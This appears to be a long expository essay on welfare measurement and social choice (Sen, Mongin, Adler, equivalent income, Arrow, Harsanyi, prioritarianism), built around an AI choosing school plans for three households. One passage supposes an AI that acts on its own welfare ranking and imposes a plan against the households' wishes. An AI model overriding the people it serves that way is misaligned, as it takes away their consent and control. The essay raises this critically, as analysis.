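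If each man may decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, the prude will choose nobody, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The other man will choose to read it, so his reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it, so the three rankings form a cycle. No social decision procedure can meet all four of Sen's conditions: it must work whatever people happen to prefer, follow unanimous preferences, give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each, and never produce cycles.

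Sen's conflict arises from preferences about what somebody else reads, so a planner could avoid it by ignoring meddlesome preferences. That would not resolve the conflict in the apples and bread example, where neither person cares what the other eats. Neither is misinformed, and both still prefer the allocation that dominance ranks lower.

### Unanimity about welfare

A defender of objective standards can reply that the Pareto principle is wrong to link what individuals prefer with what is good overall. John Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, calls the principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" for this reason. He thinks we should link either individuals' preferences with what ought to come about, as democrats do, or the good of individuals with the general good.

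In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) formulates a version of the second link that he calls the principle of compatible welfare. Under this principle, the planner should choose an option if it brings more welfare to every member of society. This differs from following preferences. In Mongin's example, someone may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for him overall, even after counting the frustration of stopping.

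Restated this way, the principle no longer conflicts with dominance, provided the same increasing index measures everyone's welfare. For both people to be better off in *y*, (1, 9) would have to score above (10, 2), and (9, 1) above (2, 10). But because the index rises with both goods, (10, 2) scores above (9, 1), and (2, 10) above (1, 9). The four comparisons would form a circle, so the two people can't both have more welfare in *y*.

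The restated principle no longer protects what people want. If the development scores measure the households' welfare, full schooling gives every household more welfare than short schooling, and the restated principle favours full schooling even if all three object. On a preference theory of welfare, the restatement changes little, and the clash with dominance returns. So restating the principle resolves the clash only for someone who already has good independent reasons to believe the index. It is least convincing for goods like apples and bread, where a planner who told both people that *x* was better for them would be ignoring their tastes. It seems much more convincing for goods whose value people often misjudge, such as protection from a disease they have never seen.

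### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Mongin's own objection to the Pareto principle is that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing completely about why, which he calls spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to let an international organisation build a bridge to its fast-modernising neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects heavy traffic in goods and people to end a way of life it considers backward. Everyone else treasures that way of life, and wants the bridge because they expect only light traffic and a little more convenience. Mongin thinks the organisation should give their agreement no weight.

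The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Suppose that, for either side, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −20, and peace is worth 0. If each side gives itself an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from fighting, so both prefer war. But if one side wins and the other loses, the total is −10 whatever the true odds. A planner can reject this agreement without a theory of the good life, because the two sides' beliefs cannot both be right.

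Mongin argues that a planner needs reasons for her ranking, that bare preferences are not reasons, and that she may draw only on the reasons people themselves have. When those reasons conflict, she has no basis for a verdict. The argument does not assume that anyone is irrational. A supporter of the Pareto principle will reply that bare preferences are reasons, and Mongin's premise is disputable, since if everyone in a country wants a bridge, that seems to be some reason to build it. Mongin treats political legitimacy as a separate question. He allows that what citizens decide together may bind their government even when their preferences would not settle what is best.

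His argument supports an objective standard less than it may seem to. Where reasons conflict, the planner isn't bound to follow the shared preference or to reject it, and she has no licence to bring in a standard that none of the people hold. Suppose all three households favour short schooling, but household 1 wants young people to stay in the village and thinks short schooling will keep them there, while household 2 wants them to leave and thinks it will drive them out. The obvious next step is to tell both households what happened in similar villages. At least one of them may change its mind, which would leave an ordinary disagreement between households.

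Agreement on beliefs can mislead too. Mongin describes an urn that contains many black balls and few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. If a tenth of the balls are white, someone who draws white thinks there is a one in ten chance that the number is even, because the other person would have to draw white as well. Someone who draws black puts the chance at nine in ten. So if both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is even. She should therefore reject their unanimous judgement, even though each of them reasoned correctly. If the two had compared answers, they would have corrected themselves.

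Mongin considers a compromise in which the planner follows unanimous preferences only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values behind them. Without it, a planner who must be rational about risk and follow every unanimous preference faces either a contradiction or a ranking that takes its probabilities or its values from one person alone. Mongin notes that excluding spurious agreement blocks the proof of this result. But he uses the urn example against the compromise, and the example suggests that the planner also needs to know what evidence lies behind people's shared beliefs.

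None of this removes the clash over apples and bread. The two people prefer *y* for different reasons, but those reasons don't conflict, and both will get exactly what they expect. If a difference in tastes were enough to make agreement spurious, almost every voluntary exchange would be suspect.

### Using dominance only when preferences are missing

Fleurbaey and Trannoy suggest limiting dominance to cases where a planner lacks reliable information about preferences or where using it would be wrong. As an example of the first, they note that many countries have no market in postgraduate education, so a planner there can't observe how much people would give up for it. As an example of the second, a black market in kidneys in some developing countries shows how little poor people will accept for one and how much rich people will pay, but they doubt that anyone would want to use that information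 to judge welfare.

These conditions are sensible, but they differ in how well they justify using an objective standard. A planner who doesn't know people's preferences can still go against them, for example by choosing *x* over *y* when both people wanted *y*. Her ignorance excuses her only if she couldn't reasonably have asked. The justification is stronger for an infant, who has no considered preference to discover. For the third condition, somebody has to decide which preferences it would be wrong to use, and a broad definition could let an objective standard override a great many of them. Parents' wish for short schooling might be excluded because it concerns their children's lives rather than their own, but not simply because it disagrees with the index.

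According to Decancq and colleagues, a planner can also keep the Pareto principle by requiring transfers only between people who have the same preferences but unequal bundles. This blocks the circle from *p* to *s*, but it gives the planner no view on transfers between a rich apple-lover and a poor bread-lover. The restricted principle is also much stronger than it looks, because combined with Pareto and a condition on which information the ranking may use, it forces the planner to give absolute priority to whoever is worst off.

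Fleurbaey and Trannoy's own construction keeps some of the idea of dominance at the top of the ranking. They start from the efficient allocations in which nobody has more of everything than anybody else. They then pick a reference stock of resources and score each allocation by the largest multiple of that stock that could be divided in this way without anyone preferring the result to the allocation being scored.

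With 12 apples and 12 loaves as the reference stock, the ideal division gives person 1 all the bread and person 2 all the apples. If seven-ninths of that stock were divided in the same way, their shares would be worth 28 to each of them, so *y* scores 7/9. By the same calculation, *x* scores 4/9. The ranking therefore follows their unanimous preference for *y*. But it puts the undominated, efficient allocations at the top only when the total resources are in the same proportions as the reference stock, and the planner has to choose those proportions.

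### What this means for overriding a group

The theorems concern rules that a planner applies to every possible case. They prove that a conflict will arise in at least one case, but not necessarily in the one she faces. In the original school example, household 3 ranks the plans in the opposite order from households 1 and 2, so an AI that chose full schooling based on the development index would not violate the Pareto principle.

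The proofs also don't show which principle is wrong. A preference theorist can take the apples and bread example as evidence that having more is not the same as being better off, and for goods of that sort she seems right. Someone who thinks a whole community is wrong to reject vaccination can accept every step of the proofs and conclude that unanimous preferences are sometimes bad evidence of welfare. But she has to admit that she is overriding everyone. She cannot call her standard a neutral supplement that applies only where people disagree, because rules of that form produce cyclic rankings.

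Ranking full schooling higher does not by itself give anyone the authority to impose it. A human adviser can easily give her opinion without imposing it. A system built to bring about whatever ranks highest will act on the ranking unless its designers make its actions depend on the households' consent.

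## How can one person's welfare be compared with another's?

When all three households want the same plan, an AI that follows their preferences doesn't need to compare their welfare. In the original example they disagree, so the AI has to know whether household 3 would lose more from short schooling than the other two would gain. It can tell this from the preference scores only because the example assumed that a 5 stands for the same level of welfare in every household.

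Rankings alone could not have justified that assumption. Greaves and Lederman (2016) point out in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that preference theory starts from a separate ranking for each person, with no obvious connection between Emily's ranking and Faruk's. A hedonist could at least try to compare their brain states, and an objective-list theorist could compare their circumstances.

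We can compare people's levels of welfare, to see who is better off, or differences in their welfare, to see whose gain or loss is larger. For example, a donor who gives five dollars towards a mosquito net loses much less than the child who sleeps under it gains. Neither comparison determines the result of the other. A rich patient may be better off than a poor commuter and still gain more from an operation than the commuter would from a bus pass.

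Adler and Decancq start from the principle that two people with the same bundle and the same preferences are equally well off. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't help us compare people who want different things. Their preferences over gambles provide more information. If someone is indifferent between bundle B and an even chance of A or C, her utility for B is halfway between her utilities for A and C. But these utilities still have no fixed zero or unit. In one of Adler and Decancq's examples, three bundles have utilities of 1, 3 and 5 for one person and 1, 5 and 4 for another. Multiplying the first person's numbers by 50 makes her better off than the second with every bundle. Adding 10 to the second person's numbers instead makes him better off with every bundle. Neither change affects what anybody prefers, so any method of comparison needs a further assumption.

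### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

The simplest assumption is that everybody's best option is equally good for them and everybody's worst is equally bad. A planner can then give each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, and use gambles to place the rest. The preference scores in the school example become:

| Plan | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
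| B (mixed) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C (full) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each household's original scores happened to span 4 points, so the relative sizes of their gains and losses stay the same, but their levels change. Under full schooling, all three households originally scored 5, whereas now two are at the bottom of the scale and one is at the top.

Scoring each person's best option 1 and worst option 0 assumes that the difference between the two matters equally to everyone, which is often false. Suppose one person slightly prefers tea to coffee, and coffee makes another person seriously ill. If those are the only options, both people get a 1 for tea and a 0 for coffee.

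The scaled scores also depend on which options are available. Suppose the AI adds a distant boarding school, which household 1 would have scored at −11 on the original scale and which the other two find tolerable. Household 1's original scores now span 20 points, so the scaled gap between short and full schooling shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Adding a plan that nobody would pick has reduced the household's stake in that choice by four-fifths. Scaling over every possible life would avoid this, but someone would have to work out each person's best and worst possible lives.

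The method is arguably fair because it limits how much any one person can influence the result, which is a reason to use it for something like a vote. But its fairness doesn't show that the person who dislikes coffee has as much at stake as the person coffee makes ill.

Greaves and Lederman suggest a related idea that doesn't need gambles. If there are finitely many options, two people are equally well off when their options have the same position in their respective rankings, and the planner measures differences in welfare by counting the steps between positions. This treats every step as the same size, so it has the same problem with tea and coffee.

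### Preferences about being somebody else

Harsanyi hoped to derive comparisons from what philosophers call extended preferences. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Ranking such alternatives compares the two people's levels of welfare, and preferences between gambles over them would also compare differences in welfare.

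Greaves and Lederman think Makena can coherently prefer to be Laurence, even though she could not have been him. They borrow David Lewis's example of a madman called Heimson who believes that he is the philosopher Hume. Heimson might know that Heimson isn't Hume, but still have a false belief about which of them he is. If beliefs of this kind make sense, so do preferences about which person to be, and people often prefer things they know will never happen.

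A harder problem is that people's extended preferences may differ. Harsanyi thought people would agree once the alternatives included everything that had caused each person's tastes. John Broome objected with the example of Olga, who values intellectual achievement, and Neil, who values high earnings. Even if Olga imagines having had an upbringing that made her love money, she can still prefer to be an academic who loves academic life.

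Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of dealing with such disagreement fails. Suppose that informed, rational people can disagree even about which life would be better for Neil. Neil would rather be a banker than work in a university. Olga may think so little of banking that she would choose the university if she had to be Neil, even with all his tastes. A theory that counts Olga's preference against his is no longer a preference theory of Neil's welfare. If the theory instead ranks lives by each person's preferences about their own life, and by everyone's preferences wherever they all agree, the ranking can be circular.

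If we instead require that a fully informed person never prefers a worse life to a better one, then neither of two lives can be better than the other whenever informed people disagree about them. A single informed person who regards education as a curse would prevent us from saying that an educated person is better off than an uneducated one in otherwise similar circumstances. In a whole country, such disagreements would rule out almost every comparison between people.

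The remaining possibility is that everyone would have the same preferences if fully informed. Comparisons are then possible, but the theory explains nothing. One life is better than another because informed people prefer it, and people count as informed and rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman liken this to claiming that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about arithmetic.

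This is a convincing argument against deriving every comparison from preferences alone, but it is less of a problem for a planner who admits that she is making her own judgement. Adler had already treated Makena's supposed preference as a belief about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman reply, correctly, that such a belief can't make the comparison true, but a planner may still have to act on one. They also mention that it may be a basic fact that some people want things more strongly than others do. Heathwood's method of summing the intensity of desires needs such facts to compare people.

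### Adler's method based on gambles

Adler turned Harsanyi's idea into a method of measurement. It has four steps:

1. Find out which gambles over bundles each person prefers, and use them to assign a utility, *u*(*a*), to every bundle *a*.
2. Defer to those preferences when judging which gambles are better for her.
3. Treat an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of welfare as no better and no worse than staying put.
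4. Choose a low bundle and a high bundle, and assume that everybody would be equally well off with the low one, whatever their preferences, and equally well off with the high one.

The second and third steps together imply that a person's welfare is her utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The fourth supplies those. Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, write the result as

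*w*(*a*) = (*u*(*a*) − *u*(low)) / (*u*(high) − *u*(low)).

Suppose the low bundle is destitution with severe illness and the high bundle is wealth with perfect health. Eva is indifferent between her present life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the high bundle and a 20 per cent chance of the low one, so her welfare is 0.8. Finn has the same income and health, but he is indifferent when the chance of the high bundle is 60 per cent, so his welfare is 0.6.

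Unlike 0-to-1 scaling, this method uses the same endpoints for everyone. Decancq and Neumann set the endpoints at the least and the most of every attribute, so the two methods give the same results if everyone prefers more of each. The fourth assumption seems more plausible at the bottom endpoint than at the top. A monk and a property developer may be equally badly off when they are starving, but a fortune would probably benefit the developer more.

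If Eva and Finn rank all certain outcomes identically and differ only in that Eva dislikes risk more, Eva counts as better off just because she is more cautious. Supporters of equivalent income object that a life already led contains no uncertainty, so attitudes to risk should not affect how good it was. Adler's reply, reported in Adler and Decancq, is that people constantly face risky choices and want to know which is in their interest, so a theory of welfare has to cover gambles. He is right about that, but Eva's caution may just be an attitude to risk, with little bearing on how good her life is. Sen and the economist John Weymark have both challenged the use of preferences between gambles to measure the size of welfare gaps.

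### Equivalent income

Equivalent income needs only rankings of certain outcomes. It is the income that, together with a reference level of everything else, a person would find exactly as good as her present situation. If *y* is her income, *b* is her health and *b̃* is the reference level of health, her equivalent income *y\** satisfies

(*y*, *b*) *I* (*y\**, *b̃*),

where *I* means that she is indifferent.

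Suppose Ada and Bo have the same illness, and the reference level is full health:

| | Income now | Income she or he would accept in full health | Value of a cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Bo | 24,000 | 23,000 | 1,000 |

Bo's equivalent income is 23,000 and Ada's is 20,000, so Bo counts as better off, even though he has less money than Ada and no more of anything else.

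Ada's higher income can't fully explain why she would give up more than Bo for a cure. If she had Bo's preferences, she would think 30,000 with the illness better than 24,000 with it, and therefore better than 23,000 in full health, so her equivalent income would be above Bo's. Her equivalent income is lower than his because the illness matters more to her. She may love climbing mountains, for example, while he likes to stay at home.

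In this way, respect for preferences conflicts with the dominance principle. The verdict is reasonable if Bo never cared for anything the illness prevents. It is much less reasonable if he too used to climb mountains and has learned not to mind being unable to, because the low value he places on a cure then reflects adaptation. Equivalent income doesn't depend on how cheerful people are in general, but it can't correct trade-offs that have adapted to deprivation.

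Decancq and colleagues explain how equivalent income gets a common scale from people's rankings, even though Arrow's theorem seems to rule this out. Arrow required the social ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Equivalent income does not meet this requirement, because it also uses how Ada ranks each of them against healthy lives that are not among her options.

The reference level makes a large difference. If the planner took the illness as the reference, Ada's equivalent income would be 30,000 and Bo's 24,000, so Ada would count as better off, even though neither person's preferences have changed. Decancq and Neumann suggest choosing a level at which income alone is enough to compare people. Full health is a natural candidate, since nearly everybody wants it and two healthy people don't need compensation for illness, however much they value health. Not being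 unemployed is another natural candidate.

Schooling has no such obvious reference level. If full schooling is the reference, then under plan C every household's equivalent income equals its actual income. Household 1's dislike of the plan no longer affects the comparison, so the choice of reference has reintroduced an objective standard. Adler and Decancq describe an alternative that uses the level each person likes best as the reference. Under full schooling, household 1's equivalent income would then be below its actual income, while household 3's would not. This fits a preference theory better, although it assumes that two households with the same income are equally well off whenever each has its favourite plan.

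Treating differences in equivalent income as differences in welfare requires a further judgement. A rise from 20,000 to 21,000 may add more to a person's welfare than a rise from 80,000 to 81,000. A planner who thinks so could measure welfare by the logarithm of equivalent income, which would keep Bo ahead of Ada but change the size of everyone's gains.

### Asking people how satisfied they are

A planner could avoid reference points and gambles by asking people to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10, but the ratings are comparable only if people use the scale in the same way. According to Decancq and Neumann, a person first judges how her life compares with other lives she might have had, and then turns that judgement into a number. The number can depend on her personality, her expectations and how she understands the labels.

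In an example from Adler and Decancq, Anne is an optimist and Bob is a pessimist. They have the same preferences, and both think Bob's situation is better than Anne's, but Anne reports higher satisfaction. A planner who helped whichever of them reported lower satisfaction would choose Bob, even though both think Anne is worse off.

Some of these differences should cancel out in averages over large groups, if optimists are equally common in each. Adaptation won't, because people who have lowered their expectations tend to be deprived. Expensive tastes create the opposite problem. Arrow imagined someone who is miserable without plovers' eggs and claret from before the nineteenth-century vine blight, and few people would want a welfare system to compensate him.

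In *What good is happiness?*, Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq propose using satisfaction surveys to learn what people prefer, without treating the scores as levels of welfare. If becoming ill lowers people's satisfaction as much as losing 5,000 of income, that suggests avoiding the illness is worth about 5,000 to them. A person's general optimism then matters less, provided the researcher can separate it from the effects of income and health.

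### One index for everybody

An objective index makes comparison easy. The planner measures each person's income, health and schooling and combines the results in one formula. She needn't ask anybody about gambles, imaginary incomes or being someone else, and she can compare levels and differences of welfare by arithmetic. This assumes that the formula is right for everyone.

Decancq and Neumann give the general form of most such indices:

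*CI* = [*w*₁*f*₁(*x*₁)^β + … + *w*ₘ*f*ₘ(*x*ₘ)^β]^(1/β).

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the person's attributes, each *f* converts an attribute to a common scale, each *w* is a weight, and β determines how much a gain in one attribute can make up for a loss in another. Suppose Gita scores 0.9 for income and 0.1 for health, Hal scores 0.45 for both, and the weights are equal. With β = 1, the index is a simple average, which is 0.50 for Gita and 0.45 for Hal. With β = −1, the index penalises imbalance, so Gita's falls to 0.18 while Hal's stays at 0.45.

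Statistical methods can derive weights from patterns in the data, such as which attributes tend to occur together, but those patterns don't show how much each attribute matters to a life. Decancq and Neumann cite Andrea Brandolini's warning against "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task". A planner can avoid weights by reporting each attribute separately, but then she can compare two people only when one does at least as well as the other on every attribute. Separate totals for illness and poverty also don't show whether the same people are ill and poor.

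Using one formula for everybody ignores what each person cares about. Any index that rises with income puts Ada ahead of Bo, however much her illness troubles her. Such an index can also be wrong about what would help her. Ada would gladly exchange 30,000 with the illness for 21,000 in full health, but an index in which the cure is worth less than 9,000 would count this as a loss.

### How far the measures disagree

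These choices would matter less if every measure identified roughly the same people as worst off. Decancq and Neumann tested this with 2010 data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large yearly household survey. Their sample was 14,027 people aged 25 or over in 8,657 households, and they compared five measures: income, an objective index, life satisfaction, equivalent income and the measure based on gambles.

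Decancq and Neumann described each person's life by income, health and whether she was unemployed. The health score ran from 0 to 100 and drew on disability, pain, visits to the doctor and similar indicators. The survey did not ask people how much income they would give up for better health, so Decancq and Neumann estimated preferences from people's answers about life satisfaction.

Less than 1 per cent of the sample, or fewer than about 140 people, was in the bottom tenth on all five measures. The figure would have been 10 per cent, or about 1,400 people, if the measures had agreed perfectly, and 0.001 per cent if they had been unrelated, so the measures are related. But more than nine-tenths of the people in the bottom tenth on any one measure were outside it on at least one of the others.

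Adler and Decancq report that equivalent income and the measure based on gambles resembled each other more than they resembled the other three measures. Some of that resemblance is unsurprising, since both relied on preferences estimated from the same answers about satisfaction. But Schokkaert and Decancq found some substantial differences between the two in a later study of whether Russia made social progress between 1995 and 2005.

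Satisfaction and equivalent income also identified different groups as worst off in a panel of Russians from 1995 to 2003, according to *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2015). The people who reported the least satisfaction spent more, were healthier and had nicer houses than those with the lowest equivalent incomes. A programme for the least satisfied would therefore have missed many people who were worse off according to the trade-offs the researchers estimated.

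Those estimates are the weakest part of the evidence. A few satisfaction scores from one person reveal little about how she would trade income for health, so researchers have to pool people who seem alike. Ada and Bo might therefore end up with the same estimated preferences. *Does going beyond income make a difference?* describes a study of Flemish adults in which the type of satisfaction question made little difference to the overall ranking by equivalent income but somewhat changed the profile of the worst off. So the method may be least reliable for the worst off, whom a planner most wants to identify.

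The German study also assumed that households share their income equally. It divided each household's income by a total that counted the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3, so each member of a couple with two children and 4,200 euros a month counted as having 2,000. A wife whose husband kept most of the money would appear as well off as he was on every measure that used her income, unless her health or employment differed from his. None of the formulas can correct this, because the survey recorded only the household's income, not each member's share.

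## Should welfare be summed, multiplied or judged by the worst off?

Suppose the AI has overcome these problems and its preference scores for the three households are comparable. It has three scores for each school plan but still no ranking of the plans. Under short schooling, two households score 9 and the third scores 1, while under full schooling all three score 5. Someone has to decide whether raising the third household from 1 to 5 matters more than keeping the other two at 9.

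### Why rankings are not enough

Economists once hoped to avoid comparing people's welfare by working only from how each person ranks the options. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no such method is satisfactory in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a social one:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
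- It always produces an ordering, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- It follows unanimous preferences (the weak Pareto principle).
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become society's.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all five. Majority voting, for example, can produce Condorcet's cycle.

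The school example shows how little information such a procedure can use. Household 3 scores the plans 1, 4 and 5. If it scored them 4.8, 4.95 and 5 instead, it would hardly care which plan the AI chose. But it would still rank the plans in the same order, so the social ranking would have to stay the same.

Measuring how strongly each household feels doesn't help by itself. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, report Amartya Sen's proof that Arrow's result survives if we can measure each person's welfare gaps but can't compare them with another person's. Household 3's two sets of scores differ only in their zero point and unit, and preferences between gambles determine neither.

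Arrow ruled out comparing utilities between people because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Blackorby and Bossert think allowing such comparisons is the most promising way to avoid his impossibility result. If a score of 5 means the same level of welfare for every household, the AI can rank options by the sum of the scores, their product or the lowest score, and none of these methods makes anyone a dictator.

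All three methods are welfarist, which means they rank outcomes only by how well off people are in them. Blackorby and Bossert defend welfarism with Robert Goodin's argument that a change which makes nobody better off is an empty gesture. Welfarism doesn't require a preference theory of welfare, because welfare could equally be measured by an objective list. But it leaves out rights and promises, except where they affect somebody's welfare.

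### A family of rules

For positive scores, one formula covers the sum, the product and the minimum. It is the power mean:

*M*ₚ = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^p)^(1/p),

where uᵢ is person *i*'s welfare and n is the number of people. The number p determines how much low scores matter.

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. If the population is fixed, this ranks outcomes the same way as the sum, which is the utilitarian rule. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the nth root of the product of the scores. Economists call this Nash welfare after John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should maximise the product of their gains. In the limit as p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. Hardly anyone defends values of p above 1, which favour people who are already well off.

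| Plan | Household scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 9, 9, 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| B (mixed) | 7, 6, 4 | 17 | 168 | 4 |
| C (full) | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

The sum favours A, the product favours B and the minimum favours C, although nobody has changed a single score.

The designer can choose a plan here without knowing p exactly. A wins if p is above about 0.58, B wins if p is between about −3.4 and 0.58, and C wins if p is lower. The choice of p matters even for a system that sees only rankings. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) shows that when voters' scores are random, the best number of points to give an option for each first or second place depends on p.

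### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a gain in welfare matters more, morally, the worse off the person who gets it. Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, defends a rule that ranks outcomes by the total

*g*(u₁) + *g*(u₂) + … + *g*(uₙ),

where *g* rises with welfare but ever more slowly. If *g* is the square root, raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the total and raising someone from 8 to 9 adds 0.17. If *g* is the logarithm, the ratio between the two is nearly 6 to 1, and the rule ranks outcomes exactly as the product does. Every power mean with a finite p below 1 is prioritarian in this sense.

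The prioritarian gives extra weight to a poor person's gain even after converting pounds into welfare. This goes beyond the familiar point that a pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, which a utilitarian accepts as a claim about how money produces welfare. The prioritarian also needn't think that equality is good in itself. On Adler's rule, how much a person's gain matters depends on how well off that person is, not on how well off others are.

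The minimum gives the worst off absolute priority but ignores everyone else. It ranks scores of 5, 9 and 9 no higher than 5, 5 and 5, even though two households gain a lot and nobody loses. Leximin corrects this by comparing the worst off in each outcome first, then the next worst off if those are tied, and so on, so it ranks 5, 9 and 9 higher. Unlike Adler's rule, it never lets gains to better-off people, however large, make up for a loss to the worst off.

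### What each rule has to compare

Changing the scores in different ways reveals which comparisons a rule relies on:

| Change | Largest sum | Largest product | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Multiply household 3's scores by 5 | C | B | B |
| Add 10 to household 3's scores | A | A | A |
| Take the square root of every score | B | B | C |

Multiplying household 3's scores by 5 makes its gains and losses five times as large. The sums become 23, 33 and 35, so C now has the highest sum. The products become 405, 840 and 625, so their order doesn't change. Adding 10 to household 3's original scores instead raises every sum by 10, so A still has the highest sum. But the products become 891, 588 and 375, so the option with the highest product changes from B to A.

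The AI needs to know how one household's gains compare in size with another's to use the sum, but not which household is better off. To use the minimum or leximin, it needs to know only who is better off. Taking the square root of every score changes the sizes of the gaps but not the order of the households, so the AI would still choose C under the minimum.

Nash welfare requires neither kind of comparison, but it does require a meaningful zero for each household. If household 3's zero is 10 points lower than the AI assumed, its scores should be 11, 14 and 15, and B is no longer the best plan. In Nash's bargaining problem, zero is what each person would have without an agreement. Schooling has no equally obvious zero. It might be having no school, or a life barely worth living, and these could give different results. Negative scores don't work in a product, because scores of −2 and −3 multiply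 to 6, the same as scores of 2 and 3.

Other prioritarian power means need a meaningful zero as well as comparisons between households, which makes it harder to compromise between the sum and the worst off. Blackorby and Bossert describe the options for a planner who can compare levels and gaps but has no meaningful zero. Suppose there are at least three people, and the rule treats them impartially, counts a change as an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses, doesn't always side with the better-off person in a conflict, and ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect. Then the rule is either leximin or one that follows the sum whenever the sums differ. The Kolm-Pollak rule, which adds up −e^(−γu) for each person, gives some priority to the worse off without needing a zero. But it needs a fixed unit, because γ sets the strength of that priority and its meaning would change if every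 score doubled.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955, John Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to show that any reasonable planner must add. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, so she ranks gambles by the average of her utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The planner's ranking of gambles follows the same theory.
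3. The planner's ranking of gambles follows the Pareto principle, and treats two gambles as equally good if everyone is indifferent between them.

Harsanyi concluded that the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, *a*₁u₁ + … + *a*ₙuₙ. His premises seem modest, and they do not include a rule that utilities should be added.

The other rules can reject a gamble that everyone affected prefers. Suppose two people can each have 4.9 for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. Each expects an average of 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. The toss also gives a higher total, 10 whichever way the coin lands, compared with 9.8 for the safe option. But it gives a lower product (9 against about 24), a lower minimum (1 against 4.9) and a lower sum of square roots (4 against 4.4). A planner who uses any of these three rules will therefore refuse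 to toss the coin.

Adler accepts this consequence. He keeps expected utility theory for the planner and rejects the third premise. The planner knows in advance that the toss will leave somebody at 1, and by prioritarian standards either result is worse than the safe option. This reply is serious, but it means overriding two people who know the odds and agree about them. That should trouble prioritarians who object to planners overriding unanimous preferences about schooling.

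Peter Diamond attacked the second premise. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a treatment that only one can have. Many people think it is better to toss a coin than simply to give the treatment to one of them. Expected utility theory rules this out, because a gamble's value is an average of the values of its results and can't be higher than all of them.

Sen and Weymark's doubts about measuring welfare by gambles also apply to the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose three lives contain 1, 4 and 9 units of welfare, and a cautious woman is indifferent between 4 for certain and an even chance of 1 or 9. Her utility for the middle life must then be halfway between the other two, so her utilities could be 1, 2 and 3, the square roots of her welfare. If everyone is equally cautious, a planner who follows the theorem will add up the square roots of people's welfare. This is a prioritarian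 rule, so the theorem does not support adding welfare itself.

A utilitarian can answer that a rational person is neutral about risks to her own welfare, so if she is indifferent to the gamble, we must have measured her welfare wrongly. Adler's own method of measuring welfare also assumes this neutrality, so he can't use Sen's objection and has to reject the third premise instead. The objection seems decisive for anyone who doubts that assumption. Harsanyi's theorem shows how to combine utilities taken from gambles, but we need a further argument to connect those utilities to how well people's lives go.

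The theorem also does not determine the weights. Giving household 3 a weight of 5 has the same effect as multiplying its scores by 5, and either change gives C the largest sum instead of A. Equal weights require both impartiality and comparable units.

### Who may lose so that others can gain?

Choosing A over B gives household 1 two more points, household 2 three more and household 3 three fewer. One person could sensibly accept a loss of 3 for a gain of 5 in their own life, but here household 3 bears the loss and gets none of the gain. Rawls complained that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were a single person. Adler similarly argues that each person has a separate claim to have her interests respected.

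Utilitarians can reply that they count household 3's loss in full, while the other rules discount the gains of households 1 and 2 merely because those households are better off. They can add that our intuitions may come from cases about money, where an extra pound does little for the rich, whereas the scores already account for that. This is a good reply when everyone ends up fairly well off, but it is much less convincing here, where household 3 is left with a score of 1.

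Leximin goes wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a million households have a score of 9 and one has a score of 4. Leximin would lower the million to 4.02 to raise the one to 4.01. Rawls could reply that his principle applied only to a society's main institutions and to primary goods such as income, where he thought such extreme choices would not arise. That reply doesn't help the designer of an AI that may have to rank any outcome. A household that loses nearly 5 points so that another can gain a hundredth of a point surely has a complaint too, which counts against the argument that the worst-off household's complaint is always the strongest.

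Nash welfare avoids both extremes in the school example. However, the property that lets it work without a common unit also makes it insensitive to how much is at stake. If household 3 cares five times as much as the AI first thought, the ranking of plans doesn't change. That may be an advantage when the AI can't check what people report, because a household can't gain influence by multiplying all its scores by the same number. It could still gain influence by reporting a score close to zero for any plan it disliked, and a score of exactly zero would veto that plan. If one household's score were zero under every plan, all the products would be zero and the rule would give no guidance.

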